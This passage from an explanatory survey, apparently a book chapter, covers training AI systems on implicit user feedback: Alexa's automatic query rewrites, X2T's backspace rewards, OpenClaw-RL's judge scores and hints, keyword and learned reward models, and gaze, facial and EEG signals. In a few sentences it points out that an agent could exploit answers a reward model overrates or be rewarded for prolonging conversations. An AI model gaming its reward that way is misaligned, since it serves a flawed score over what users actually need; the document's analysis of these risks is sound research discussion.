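Rephrasing is more informative than leaving, because the second attempt may show what the user meant by the first. But it can also mislead, and Sano and colleagues found no error in 38.7 per cent of their pairs, such as when someone asked about the weather today and then tomorrow. Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, had enough users for its developers to look for patterns across many people's attempts. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes how the resulting system turned those patterns into automatic corrections.

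The system first divides three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers into sessions. A session contains successive requests from one customer to one device, with gaps of at most 45 seconds. Alexa's language software has already assigned each request an interpretation, such as "play music, album name: Despicable Me". Many wordings share an interpretation, so the system can combine data from people who asked for the same thing in different words.

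Next, the system adds a final label to each session, marking it as a success or a failure. If the customer's last word was "stop", the system removes that word and labels the session a failure. A session is also a failure if it ended after Alexa failed to find what the customer had asked for. All other sessions count as successes. Amazon's *How we taught Alexa to correct her own defects* gives the example of a song that the customer lets play for a substantial time.

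The sessions together form an *absorbing Markov chain*. A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the others, and an absorbing state is one that can't be left once entered. Amazon compares it to Snakes and Ladders, where a player's current square determines the chances of landing on any other, and the game ends at the last square. Each interpretation is a state, and success and failure are the two absorbing states. The software estimates each probability by counting how often customers went from one state to the next.

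Suppose Alexa hears "Despicable Me" as "stickable me". In the example that Ponnusamy and colleagues work through, a customer in this state has a 25 per cent chance of each of four outcomes. She may land in the same state again, reach either of two other wrong interpretations, or fail. From both of the other wrong interpretations, customers always go on to the correct album, which always succeeds. If x is the chance of eventually reaching the album from "stickable me", then

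x = ¼x + ¼ + ¼

so x is ⅔. Two-thirds of sessions that start with the misheard title end successfully at the album, and none end successfully at the misheard title. The system therefore learns to replace the title with the album. This example uses only three sessions, and the real system required more customers and interactions before it trusted such estimates.

For the general case, let Q be the table of probabilities of moving between interpretations. The score for replacing interpretation s with interpretation t is

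score(s → t) = P(success | t) × N(s, t), where N = I + Q + Q² + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix, which accounts for the starting point, and each power of Q accounts for one more step. N(s, t) is the average number of times a session starting at s visits t. Multiplying it by the chance of succeeding directly from t gives the share of sessions starting at s that end successfully at t. The system chooses the t with the highest share, and if that is s itself, it leaves the request unchanged. With about a million interpretations, the full calculation was impractical, so the software followed paths of up to five steps and solved a small version of the problem for each starting point.

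The results go into a lookup table that pairs requests with rewrites, such as "play babe shark" with "play baby shark". When a customer makes a request, Alexa checks the table before interpreting it and substitutes any matching rewrite without asking for confirmation. Amazon updated the table daily. A separate check compared how often customers had trouble with and without each rewrite, and blocked rewrites that performed significantly worse.

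The software uses implicit signals to change its behaviour by filling in a table from counts, not by policy-gradient learning, which Cursor uses for Tab. Customers do the exploring when they search for a wording that works, and the software does not try out rewrites of its own to see how people react.

In a live test lasting over two weeks, the rewrites reduced the defect rate by more than 30 per cent compared with leaving the same kinds of request alone. Three months after launch, 11.8 distinct rewrites significantly improved customers' experience for each one that significantly worsened it. That ratio excludes rewrites with no significant effect and counts each rewrite once, however often it was used. Amazon measured defects with its own model, which judged each exchange from the customer's words and Alexa's response. In a more independent check, human annotators examined 5,679 rewrites,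 from which Ponnusamy and colleagues estimated an accuracy of 93.4 per cent and a win-loss ratio of 12.0.

Alexa learned some bad rewrites, such as replacing a request for Lil Wayne's *Carter Five* with one for *Carter Four*. Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that such errors arise when a request fails for a time and people settle for something similar. The logs then contain a failed request followed by a successful one, just as when someone corrects a misheard title. Other bad rewrites arose when people tried so many things that their sessions shared only a generic request, such as "shuffle my songs".

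Park and colleagues, also at Amazon, used rephrasing to retrain Alexa's language software instead of rewriting requests before they reached it. One model identifies requests that are likely to fail in a way the language software could fix. A second model chooses a better interpretation from the software's own candidates. It learns from pairs in which a request failed and a rephrased version succeeded, assuming that the interpretation of the rephrased request was also right for the original. The corrected examples serve as labelled data for ordinary supervised learning.

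This approach can affect requests that no one has made before, whereas a lookup table corrects only requests already in it. In a comparison of 2,000 requests, the retrained software interpreted 367 better and 196 worse, with nearly all the rest tied. That is 1.9 wins per loss, which is lower than the 11.8 for Ponnusamy and colleagues. The ratios are not directly comparable, since Park and colleagues compared individual interpretations and Ponnusamy and colleagues compared rewrites after a filter had blocked many of the bad ones. The net gain was 26 per cent of requests for general knowledge but only 1 per cent of requests for shopping, and the shopping gain was not statistically significant.

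### When corrections contaminate the log

Once Alexa began rewriting requests, the rewrites changed the data used for its next update. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which Alexa mishears a request for the song "Team" as "play theme". The system learns to replace this with "play team by Lorde", and customers stop complaining. If the log records only the original request and the successful result, "play theme" appears to succeed without a rewrite. The system then drops the rewrite, the failures return, and after enough of them it learns the same rewrite again.

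Recording every rewrite as a separate step causes the opposite problem. Suppose Alexa wrongly changes "play la da dee" to "play lady". The customer has to ask again, so her original request looks defective in the log, although it would have worked unchanged.

The 2022 version gives each rewrite a weight between these two treatments. It compares how often requests succeed with and without the rewrite and estimates the probability that rewriting is better. If 6 out of 10 requests succeeded without the rewrite and 8 out of 10 with it, that probability is about 0.8, assuming no prior opinion about either success rate. With 60 and 80 out of 100, it is above 0.99. The system also reduces the weight if the customer's next request looks or sounds like the rewrite, since she may be correcting it.

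In nearly six weeks of live tests across 11 regional versions of Alexa in six languages, this version had up to 31.22 per cent fewer defects than the earlier one. That was the best result, and the typical reduction was smaller. But the comparison over time supports the explanation. When the researchers kept retraining both versions on new feedback, the older one got worse at choosing rewrites while the newer one improved.

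### Backspace as a penalty

Undoing an action is usually a clearer sign of failure than switching or rephrasing, because it comes immediately and applies to one particular action. *X2T* (Gao, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) used undoing to train a typing interface for people who cannot operate a keyboard. In the main experiment, the screen showed eight words in a circle and the user looked at the one she wanted. A webcam photographed her eyes, and the interface selected a word. If the word was wrong, she pressed backspace.

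The reward r is 0 if the user deletes the word and 1 if she does not. Because the interface always has to choose a word, this has the same effect on its choices as a penalty of −1 for each deletion and no penalty otherwise. In an earlier draft of the paper, *XT2*, the user wants "banana" and the interface types "apple". When she deletes it, the interface stores the eye image, the word "apple" and a reward of 0, so it learns that "apple" was wrong but not which word she wanted.

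A reward model then learns to predict, from an eye image x and a possible word u, the probability that the user will keep the word. The interface combines this with its original method, which estimates where the user is looking:

π(u | x) ∝ p(r = 1 | x, u) × π̄(u | x)

Here π̄ is the probability that the original method assigns to the word, p is the reward model's prediction, and π is the new policy. The ∝ means that the interface rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Suppose the original method gives "apple" 60 per cent and "banana" 40 per cent, but the reward model predicts that the user would keep "apple" with probability 0.3 and "banana" with probability 0.8. The products are 0.18 and 0.32, so the new policy gives "banana" 64 per cent. In the eye-tracking experiment, the interface always chose the word with the highest probability under the new policy.

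After each selection, the software changes the reward model's parameters θ by one small step that makes the recorded rewards more probable:

θ ← θ + η ∇θ Σ log pθ(r | x, u)

The sum is over stored selections, η sets the step size, and ∇θ has the same meaning as in the formula for Tab. Unlike Tab's update, this one only fits a prediction, so it can also learn from selections made by the original interface. In a separate experiment with handwriting samples from 60 people, this early training helped at first, but an interface that stopped learning afterwards fell behind.

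Twelve people tested the eye-tracking version. Each first made 250 selections with the original interface to provide early training data. They then made 250 with X2T and another 250 with the original, with half of the people using the two in the reverse order. Both interfaces began with the same accuracy. The original got worse over time, perhaps because people moved their heads or the light changed, while X2T maintained its accuracy. X2T did better than the original for 10 of the 12 people. The users had adapted too. When the researchers ran X2T on eye images recorded with the original interface, it was less accurate than it had been on images from people who were using X2T.

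The participants' feedback was very accurate. In 98.6 per cent of selections, they deleted a wrong word or kept a right one. If the 1.4 per cent error rate was the same for right and wrong words, a backspace was about 70 times as likely after a wrong word as after a right one. With the same 10 per cent prior, a backspace would raise the probability of an error to 89 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for a switch to typing. Keeping the word would lower it to about 0.2 per cent. X2T also worked with much noisier feedback. When the researchers randomly reversed some of the rewards, it did worse than the original only once half of the rewards were wrong, at which point they carried no information.

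People writing their own messages would probably give less reliable feedback. The participants were copying set sentences, so they had no reason to delete a correct word in favor of a better one. Such deletions would not be random, since people may reconsider some words more often than others. The user also needs a dependable way to press backspace outside the interface, such as a button or a tube that she sips or puffs on.

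Gao, Reddy and colleagues also tried X2T with one person who had a brain implant. In a session of 300 selections, X2T chose the intended one of four buttons 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 46.3 per cent when the researchers ran the original interface on the same recordings. They generated the backspaces automatically, so the trial tested whether the interface could adapt to new brain signals when the feedback was perfect, but not whether the person could supply that feedback.

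## The user's next message as reward

A backspace shows that a word was wrong, but not which word the user wanted. In a chat, the user's next message often shows what they wanted instead. They may correct the assistant, thank it, change the subject or repeat their question, much as Alexa customers rephrased failed requests.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email Priya and move their Thursday meeting to Monday. The table shows the rest of the conversation, with the label that the user's reaction suggests for each of the assistant's actions.

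| Assistant's action | User's reaction | Type of reaction | Label for the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts four paragraphs proposing Tuesday | "Monday, not Tuesday, and make it shorter" | Correction | Bad |
| Drafts two sentences proposing Monday | "Thanks, send it" | Thanks | Good |
| Sends the email | Asks where to have lunch near Priya's office | New topic | Unclear, perhaps good |
| Names a restaurant across town | Asks again for somewhere near the office | Repeated question | Bad |
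| Names a café on the right street | Closes the window | Silence | Unknown |

A reward of −1 would record only that the first draft was bad. The user's correction also shows that a better draft would mention Monday and be shorter.

### Scores and hints in OpenClaw-RL

In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to use both kinds of information. Their system trains the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, while people use it. After each action, the system records the *next state*, which is either the user's reply or the output of a tool, such as an error message from a calendar program. The system trains on the agent's main responses and tool calls, but not on housekeeping such as organising the agent's memory.

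A second model, the judge, reads the agent's output and the next state. It first extracts an *evaluative signal*, a score for how good the action was. The score is 1 if the task moved forward, for example because the user said thanks or a tool ran without an error. It is −1 if the user corrected the agent, repeated her request or asked for a redo, and 0 if the reaction is ambiguous. The judge is instructed to count every request for a change as negative, so "Make it shorter" would score −1 even if the user had never mentioned length.

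The score A enters the update through a clipped version of the policy gradient:

loss = max(−A · ρ, −A · clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.28))

Here ρ is the probability that the current model gives to a token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer, divided by the token's probability when the agent wrote the answer. The clip function replaces values outside the range with the nearest limit. Training lowers the loss, so a score of 1 makes the answer's tokens more probable and a score of −1 makes them less probable. Training stops pushing a token's probability once it has risen by 28 per cent or fallen by 20 per cent, which limits how far one batch of replies can move the model. Every token in an answer gets the same score, so the correct greeting in a bad email is penalised along with the wrong day.

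The *directive signal* is information about what should change. If the reply contains any, the judge condenses it into a hint of one to three sentences, such as "Propose Monday and keep the email short." The system adds the hint to the original request, as though the user had included it from the start. It then runs the model over the answer the agent has already given and measures how the hint changes the probabilities at each position. For each of the four tokens v that were most probable without the hint, it computes

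A(v) = w(v) · clip(log π(v | request, hint) − log π(v | request), −1, 1)

where π is the probability the model gives to the token and w is the token's share of the total probability of those four. Suppose the draft has reached "Could we meet on", and the model gives "Tuesday" 60 per cent and "Monday" 30 per cent, with two other tokens sharing the rest. With the hint, "Tuesday" falls to 10 per cent and "Monday" rises to 70. The differences in logarithms are −1.79, which the formula clips to −1, and 0.85. After weighting, "Tuesday" gets −0.60 and "Monday" gets about 0.25. These values take the place of A in the clipped loss, so the update can correct the day without penalising the greeting.

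A badly chosen hint can change the probabilities so much that training becomes unstable. The judge therefore writes several candidate hints, and the system picks the one that changes the model's most probable tokens the least. The system weights the losses from scores and hints equally and starts an update after every 16 samples. A thank-you message would normally contribute only a score, while a correction can contribute both a score and a hint. An ambiguous reply with no usable hint contributes nothing.

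### What the simulated users taught it

Wang and colleagues tested the personal agent on three users simulated by a language model, Qwen3-32B. The users were a student doing homework, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The tasks came from a collection of school maths problems. The agent and its judge used a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The opening message of each session did not reveal the user's preference, so the agent could satisfy it in its first response only if it had learned from earlier sessions. Learning counted as complete when the agent's first response was right in three sessions in a row.

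The table gives the number of sessions this took, averaged over five trials. Mem0 and Cognee are memory systems, which leave the model unchanged and add stored information to its prompt.

| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
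| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Scores and hints worked better together than either did alone, but the choice of hint mattered. In a further test with Qwen3-32B as the agent, the combined method took 12.5 sessions with well-chosen hints and 16.1 with randomly chosen ones, which was no better than the 15.8 for scores alone.

Training compares less favourably with memory systems. When each user had a separate model, as one might expect of a personal agent, training was no faster than keeping notes. For the student it was slower, taking 19.2 sessions compared with 13.4 for Mem0. Training avoids adding stored notes to every prompt, but the experiment used eight GPUs.

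The preferences were also unusually easy to learn. The teaching assistant rejected any response shorter than 100 tokens, and the test for friendliness looked for phrases such as "well done!" These tests would not detect grading that became longer and less accurate. The student's results are harder to interpret because the main text describes a student who wants answers that don't look machine-written, but in the published instructions for the simulation, the student wants clear explanations and must not ask the agent to hide its help.

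### From keywords to trained reward models

Checking each message against a word list takes much less computing power than running a judge. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) subtract 1 from the reward if the user's next message contains a word such as "incorrect" or "redo", and add up to 1 for words such as "thanks" or "continue". They also compare the topics of the user's two most recent messages, using numerical representations of their meaning. If the similarity is below 0.2, the user has probably changed the subject, so they shrink the reward towards zero.

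A word list can misread even simple messages. "Why is answer B incorrect?" contains a complaint word but may be an interested follow-up to a good explanation. "Monday, not Tuesday" is a clear correction that may contain no complaint words. When Hao and colleagues removed half of the negative keywords, the learned result did not change, perhaps because the simulated users relied on only a few of them. But adding misleading negative keywords made the learned result almost unrelated to the original.

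Their reward does not train the chat model. The assistant keeps notes on each user's preferences, such as "when solving algebra, show each step", and selects a few for each prompt. The reward adjusts a list of 256 numbers, called a vector, which makes some notes more likely to be selected for that user:

change in vector = η · g · (r − b) · (v − μ)

Here r is the reward, b is a running average of the user's past rewards, and η is the step size. The vector v represents the notes the assistant used, and μ is the expected value of v under the current selection probabilities. A better-than-usual reward therefore moves the user's vector towards the notes that preceded it. The factor g, between 0 and 1, estimates how much the notes contributed to the user's reaction. Each user has a long-term vector, which persists across sessions, and a short-term one, which is reset each session.

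Hao and colleagues compared six versions of the assistant, each in 3,600 maths and programming sessions with the same 60 simulated users. Adding the vectors to an otherwise identical note-taking assistant raised task success from 52.0 to 55.2 per cent and cut the share of sessions that ran out of turns from 44.3 to 26.4 per cent. But an assistant with no memory had 54.3 per cent success and ran out of turns in 29.2 per cent of sessions, so the vectors mostly made up for the harm done by badly chosen notes. The clearest gain over having no memory was that users wrote about 17 per cent less. The long-term vectors remained tiny, so any benefit probably came mainly from the short-term ones.

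A reward model can learn from users' replies without a list of words to look for. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on feedback from real conversations that was graded on an ordered scale of satisfaction. On standard tests, these models matched or outperformed conventional reward models, including some with 70 billion parameters, without using pairs of answers that people had compared. They did especially well at recognising correct answers, which Peng, Qi and colleagues attribute to users typically objecting to answers that are long and wrong. These tests measure only how well a model ranks answers, and an agent trained on its scores may still find answers that the reward model overrates.

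WildFeedback, another project that trains models on chat logs, turns conversations into preference pairs, each containing a better and a worse answer to the same request. A pair can train a chat model directly, but it requires a better answer. In the email example, the log contains both drafts. If the user had complained and left, the log would contain only the bad draft, and a person or model would have to supply a better one. An ordered satisfaction score needs only one answer, but it does not show how to improve that answer.

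### How much real replies can teach

Simulated users may make this method look better than it is. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared a simulated user's replies with people's replies in real conversations. They counted feedback as fully usable if it was specific and relevant to the answer, identified a problem, and gave the assistant something to act on. A language model judged that 97.0 per cent of the simulated tasks had fully usable feedback, compared with 50.4 per cent of the real ones. Adjusted for task type, the figures were 96.7 and 54.0 per cent. OpenClaw-RL's learning speeds and the keyword results both come from simulated users, so either system might learn much more slowly from real users.

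Liu and colleagues had already called feedback from chat logs a noisy learning signal, and the experiments by Li and colleagues suggest one reason. A single reply often contains several requests, and they should not all have the same lasting effect. Li and colleagues split each reply into parts and sort these by their relation to the original task:

- A *Fix* is something every fully valid answer must satisfy. The email had to propose Monday.
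- A *Spec* is an optional refinement that some valid answers satisfy and others do not. The user had not specified a length, so a longer email could also have been valid.
- A *Null* is a part that gives no reliable guide to improving the answer, such as a separate request for a restaurant.

Let V be the set of fully valid answers, and let V(c) be the subset that satisfies c, a part of the reply. If c describes a specific, compatible property of the answer, it is a Fix when V(c) = V and a Spec when V(c) is smaller than V but not empty. In the real conversations, one of the two models classed 19 per cent of the parts as Fixes, 43 per cent as Specs and 38 per cent as Nulls.

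Their system, SLIFT, changes the assistant's default behaviour only in response to Fixes. Like OpenClaw-RL's hint method, it compares the model's probabilities with and without the correction, and it adds a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A separate component learns from Specs. Given the request and the new answer, it either leaves the answer unchanged or proposes a refinement. One user's request for a shorter email therefore doesn't have to make every later email short.

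In tests with simulated feedback, this raised the average scores of two models, Qwen3-8B from 49.2 to 55.9 and Ministral3-14B from 49.8 to 53.2. Less selective methods, which train on every reply in the same way, did much worse. Fine-tuning on preferred answers or preference pairs built from the feedback left both models slightly below their untrained scores. A method that learned from whole replies raised Qwen3-8B's score by 0.4 points and lowered Ministral3-14B's by 1.1.

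With feedback from real conversations, the gains were smaller and limited to some abilities. Ministral3-14B's score rose from 65.9 to 69.7 per cent on a test of following precise instructions, and by 2.5 points on a test of general answer quality. Its score barely changed on a test of knowledge and reasoning, and Li and colleagues note that the conversations included little knowledge-intensive reasoning. Users can also correct only mistakes they notice. When WildReward judged new answers to held-out requests from the same source, SLIFT's win rate over the logged answers was only 1.1 points higher than the untrained model's.

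The refining component needed to learn when to leave an answer alone. When Li and colleagues trained it only on cases that needed a change, the instruction-following score fell to 57.6 per cent, about eight points below the untrained model's. A system that learns only from complaints could also start changing answers that were already good enough, because its data contain few examples of them.

### Deciding what a reply is about

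Even a clear complaint may not concern the assistant's last action. Suppose the assistant emails the wrong person and later, when the user asks about lunch, suggests a good restaurant. The user then writes, "You emailed the wrong Priya." OpenClaw-RL attaches each new message to the response just before it, so the restaurant suggestion would probably get the −1. The email may already have earned a +1, because the mail program reported no error. Together, these rewards would teach the assistant to avoid the good suggestion and repeat the misdirected email.

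The fault might also lie in the request. If the user knows two people called Priya and didn't say which one she meant, the assistant had to guess. A penalty could still be useful if it taught the assistant to ask in such cases, but it would mislead if the request was clear and she later changed her mind. OpenClaw-RL's judge cannot easily distinguish these cases, because its prompt includes the assistant's output and the next state but not the user's original request. Li and colleagues' experiments with SLIFT suggest that this context matters, since Ministral3-14B's average score fell from 53.2 to 50.7 when they withheld the original task from the model that sorted the feedback.

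Failed tools cause similar problems. If a calendar program returns an error, the judge can see it in the tool's output. If the program returns an outdated appointment without an error, the call looks successful, and the user's complaint counts against the answer that accurately reported the appointment. Scoring individual steps can still help when tool outputs are informative. Wang and colleagues added the judge's step scores to a reward for the final outcome, which raised performance from 0.19 to 0.25 on competition maths with tools. On tasks operating a computer through its screen, performance rose from 0.31 to 0.33, but they measured this on tasks the agent had trained on.

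Hao and colleagues use the factor g to divide the blame between the chat model and the notes it received. If the user complains and none of the selected notes resembles her request, the notes were probably a poor choice, so g is 0.9. If at least one note was clearly relevant, the chat model probably made the mistake, so g is 0.2. With r = −1 and b = 0, the user's vector would move 4.5 times as far in the first case as in the second. When g was fixed at 1 instead, the long-term vectors grew to about 5.5 times their normal length and pointed in substantially different directions. Attribution therefore strongly affects what the system learns, but the experiment doesn't show that the rule assigns blame correctly, since Hao and colleagues compared the results only with those of their own rule.

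If the user doesn't reply, there is no message from which to score the answer, and closing a chat is as ambiguous as leaving a voice assistant. A system that relies on replies therefore can't score the final answer in most conversations, including many answers that were good enough to end the conversation. Rewarding the assistant for any further message would not solve this, because it would also reward prolonging the conversation. A change of subject is only slightly more informative than silence. Under OpenClaw-RL's instructions, an answer scores 1 when the user "moves on" but 0 when an unrelated follow-up neither confirms nor denies success, and the question about lunch after the email fits both descriptions.

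## Inferred attention, emotion and mental effort as reward

A user who closes a chat without replying has still reacted to the answer. She may have reread a paragraph, frowned at the screen or stopped halfway down. A mouse, a webcam or scalp electrodes can record such reactions. A developer can then estimate her attention, emotion or mental effort from the recordings and use the estimate to compute a reward.

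### From a sensor to a reward

Suppose an assistant explains a letter from the tax office, and the user frowns at the second paragraph. A *sensor*, here the webcam, records her face. Software reduces the video to *features*, such as the positions of her eyebrows. A *decoder*, a model trained on labelled examples, converts the features into an *estimated state*, perhaps a 70 per cent probability that she is confused. A formula turns the estimate into a reward, such as −0.7.

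Developers usually get labelled examples by asking people how they feel or what they prefer while the sensor is running, so the method still relies on the explicit ratings it was supposed to replace, now for calibration. Some researchers instead record people watching a game in which the right moves are known. In both cases the decoder learns to predict the labels, so if people rate their comfort carelessly, it will reproduce their errors.

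Even a good decoder would not identify the cause of the frown. The assistant's explanation or the tax rules may have confused the user, or she may understand both and dislike the amount she owes.

### Mouse and gaze data

Chang and colleagues trained their mouse-and-gaze reward model on their IFLLM dataset. Fifty-nine paid online workers chose topics they wanted to learn about and asked language models 1,336 questions. The website recorded the mouse's position and the webcam software's estimate of where the worker was looking about ten times a second. In 695 cases, the worker saw two answers side by side and marked the better one, and these choices served as the labels.

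The decoder was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many small decision trees. Its inputs included the time a person spent on each answer and the furthest character they reached in it. People tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read more of it.

The page layout also affected these measurements. People looked at different parts of the left and right answers and read the left one faster. When there was only one answer, they finished it early and reread it. The mouse followed the eyes closely only on medium and long answers, because people had to move the pointer into the text box to scroll. The mouse signal therefore depends partly on the scrolling box and might be weaker on a page with a different design.

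The table shows how often each reward model predicted the preferred answer and how much its predictions improved other language models in the training experiment described below.

| Source of the preferences | Accuracy | Gain in answer score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze, without mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse, without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
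| Workers' own marks | – | 0.11 |

Text alone did little better than guessing, which would be right about half the time. The answers came from capable models, and the workers did not know the topics well enough to spot most errors. Removing the mouse data lowered accuracy more than removing the gaze data did.

The 64 per cent accuracy is probably too high. Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the pairs they later tested on. With every feature included, accuracy was 61 per cent, so the true gain over text may be closer to five points than nine. Some features also covered the time when workers were marking their preference, which ordinary users never do.

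To test whether the predictions were useful for training, Chang and colleagues first trained eight small language models, with roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters each, to imitate the collected answers. They then applied direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other. The language model GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' answers to 300 test questions before and after this second step.

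Mouse data without gaze produced by far the largest gain, about 0.35 points with a standard error of 0.05. With gaze added, the decoder got about ten more of the 695 pairs right, but the gain nearly halved. Choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy would therefore not have produced the largest gain. Chang and colleagues suspect that the decoder with gaze had fitted noise in the webcam data, which hurt longer answers most.

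It is also odd that the models learned more from guesses about people's preferences than from the preferences themselves. Chang and colleagues point out that the decoder attaches a confidence to each guess, which let them give more weight to the confident ones. The workers' marks had no confidence attached. But the text-only model used the same weighting and gained only 0.12, so the weighting can't be the whole explanation.

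In a small check on 30 questions and one of the eight models, people gave the answer a higher overall score after preference training in 37 per cent of comparisons and a lower score in 15 per cent. This supports the decoder that used both signals. The check did not cover the mouse-only version, so the evidence for its larger gain comes only from a language model's ratings.

### Learning the value of a face

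*Face valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016) used the user's facial reactions, which can appear before the user touches anything, to reduce the number of corrections an agent needed. The agent controlled a simulated artificial hand and had to choose a grip for each object, then move forward and grasp it. If the user disliked the grip, she pressed a button, which gave a reward of −5 and sent the hand back to the start.

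A webcam tracked 23 points around her eyebrows and mouth. The agent learned how much reward to expect after taking action a while her face had features x. Leaving out a refinement that spreads each correction over earlier steps, the update was

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + η [r + Q(x′, a′) − Q(x, a)]

Q is the expected total of future rewards, r is the reward just received, x′ and a′ are the next face and action, and η is the step size. Suppose all the estimates start at zero and η is 0.1. If the hand moves forward while the user is frowning and she presses the button, the estimate for that face and action falls to −0.5. After enough presses, the agent stops moving forward in response to that frown. In the experiments, it learned to keep changing grips until the user gave an approving look.

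This agent used a smile only to predict that no button press was coming, and never received a reward for the smile itself. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) instead treated the expression as an immediate reward. The agent then doesn't have to wait for another signal, but any misreading of the face becomes an error in the reward.

In the hardest test, each of the 15 rounds used a new object. The face-valuing agent needed an average of 137.4 button presses, compared with 623.6 for an agent without a webcam view of the user's face. The second agent received only the object and grip as input, so what it learned about one object helped little with the next. When there were only two grips to choose from, the agent without the webcam did better.

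Those figures come from one well-trained user, whom Veeriah and colleagues had asked to be as expressive as possible and to use simple, repeatable expressions. Such deliberate facial expressions are closer to explicit ratings than to implicit signals.

### Faces that were not trying to teach

*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied more spontaneous reactions. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers told the viewers that their pay depended on the taxi's earnings and that a camera was recording their reactions for research. They neither asked the viewers to react nor told them that the recordings would train an agent.

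The pay gave viewers a reason to want what the game rewarded, so the game's points could serve as labels and no one had to rate anything. For each event, the decoder used head movements and facial muscle activity from a short period around it to estimate the probability that the taxi had just received +6, −1 or −5. The period extended before the event, since a viewer may wince when she sees a crash coming, and after it, since reactions can come late.

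The researchers next asked whether the decoder could work out which objects were good from faces alone. With three kinds of object, there are six possible rankings. The decoder starts by treating all six as equally likely, and each reaction makes some more probable and others less:

P(ranking | event, face) ∝ P(event | face, ranking) × P(ranking)

The decoder's rankings were significantly better than chance on recordings it had not been trained on. Six of the researchers tried a similar task, watching the faces beside a version of the game that hid what the objects were. On average they ordered about 60 per cent of pairs of objects correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and the best of them reached 78 per cent. The faces therefore contained some information about the rewards, but most of the six found it hard to extract.

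In a live test with ten new viewers, the taxi used their faces to update the probability of each ranking and drove according to the most likely one. It earned more than a randomly moving taxi in nine of the ten sessions. In seven, the ranking with the highest final probability was one that would lead to the best driving. Cui and colleagues also applied the decoder to videos of people from the first experiment watching a robot sort rubbish. After they averaged the scores across viewers, the ranking of eight robot performances agreed fairly well with the true one (a rank correlation of 0.70).

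These viewers sat alone in a quiet room and only watched the agent. Someone using an assistant at work is looking at her own task, and may frown at the task rather than the assistant. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that reactions probably depend on what the viewer expects. If so, users may not smile at another correct answer from an assistant that has been reliable for months, but may smile when a bad assistant gets lucky.

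### Do expressions reveal emotion?

Many systems infer an emotion, such as happiness or anger, from a user's facial expression and then treat happiness as a positive reward. Psychologists disagree about whether this inference is justified. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues argued in a 2019 review that people express the same emotion differently depending on the person, culture and situation, and that one expression can accompany several emotions. By contrast, Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues reported in 2021 that, across six million online videos, particular expressions tended to appear in similar situations around the world.

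Both findings could be right, because a tendency that shows up across millions of videos may still be a poor guide to what one person felt at the moment that determines the agent's reward. Cui and colleagues note that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. If a user habitually smiles when things go wrong, an assistant that learns separately for each user would be misled every time.

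EMPATHIC's decoder maps facial movements directly to rewards without naming emotions, so it doesn't matter whether a raised eyebrow expresses surprise, provided it tends to follow a crash. The decoder does assume that the same movement goes with the same kind of outcome across tasks and people. Cui and colleagues warn that a decoder may work less well for groups underrepresented in its training data. They suggest training it on the individual user, which would require new labels from that user.

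### Brain signals as reward

When someone notices an error, their brain's electrical activity changes in a characteristic way within a fraction of a second. Electroencephalography (EEG) can detect this *error-related potential* through electrodes on the scalp. It occurs even when the person is only watching a machine make the mistake.

Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, recorded EEG from five people as they watched an agent play three simple games, making one move every 1.5 seconds. The researchers trained a decoder on a game where the right moves were known, so they could label each stretch of EEG as following a correct or a wrong move. They then used the decoder on a different game without retraining it. Transfer between games matters because an agent that already had the labels for its own game would not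 need a human observer.

The simplest way to use the decoder is to subtract a penalty whenever it detects an error. But then someone must watch every move the agent makes during training. Xu and colleagues therefore had people watch a limited number of games in advance, and learned a function Q that is high for moves the observer seemed to consider right. They converted it into an extra reward for each move:

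extra reward = Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the position before move a, s′ is the position after it, and the maximum is over the next possible moves. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. (In the full method, Q also contains a term that depends only on the position and makes the extra reward smoother.) The agent's total reward in its nth training game was

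reward = game reward + 3 exp(−n/80) × extra reward

The weight on the brain-based part of the reward starts at 3 and falls to about 1.1 after 80 games and 0.02 after 400. The agent relies on the observer's brain signals early on, when it rarely wins and gets little feedback from the game. Later the game's reward dominates, which limits the damage from decoding errors.

Xu and colleagues report that brain feedback made training 2.25 times faster, and that their method cut the number of moves people had to judge by about 76 per cent. They also argue that EEG is more accurate than asking people to label moves. Online workers who labelled moves by pressing keys caught 53 per cent of the wrong moves when a move came every 1.5 seconds and 22 per cent when one came every half-second, excluding trials in which the worker labelled fewer than half of the moves. But the comparison was between EEG volunteers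 in a laboratory and anonymous workers at home, so some of the difference may reflect how hard each group was trying.

An error-related potential also depends on the observer noticing the error. A user would notice if an assistant put her meeting on the wrong day. She would probably not react to a wrong figure in its explanation of her tax letter, because she asked for the explanation to learn the correct information.

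### Ratings against EEG

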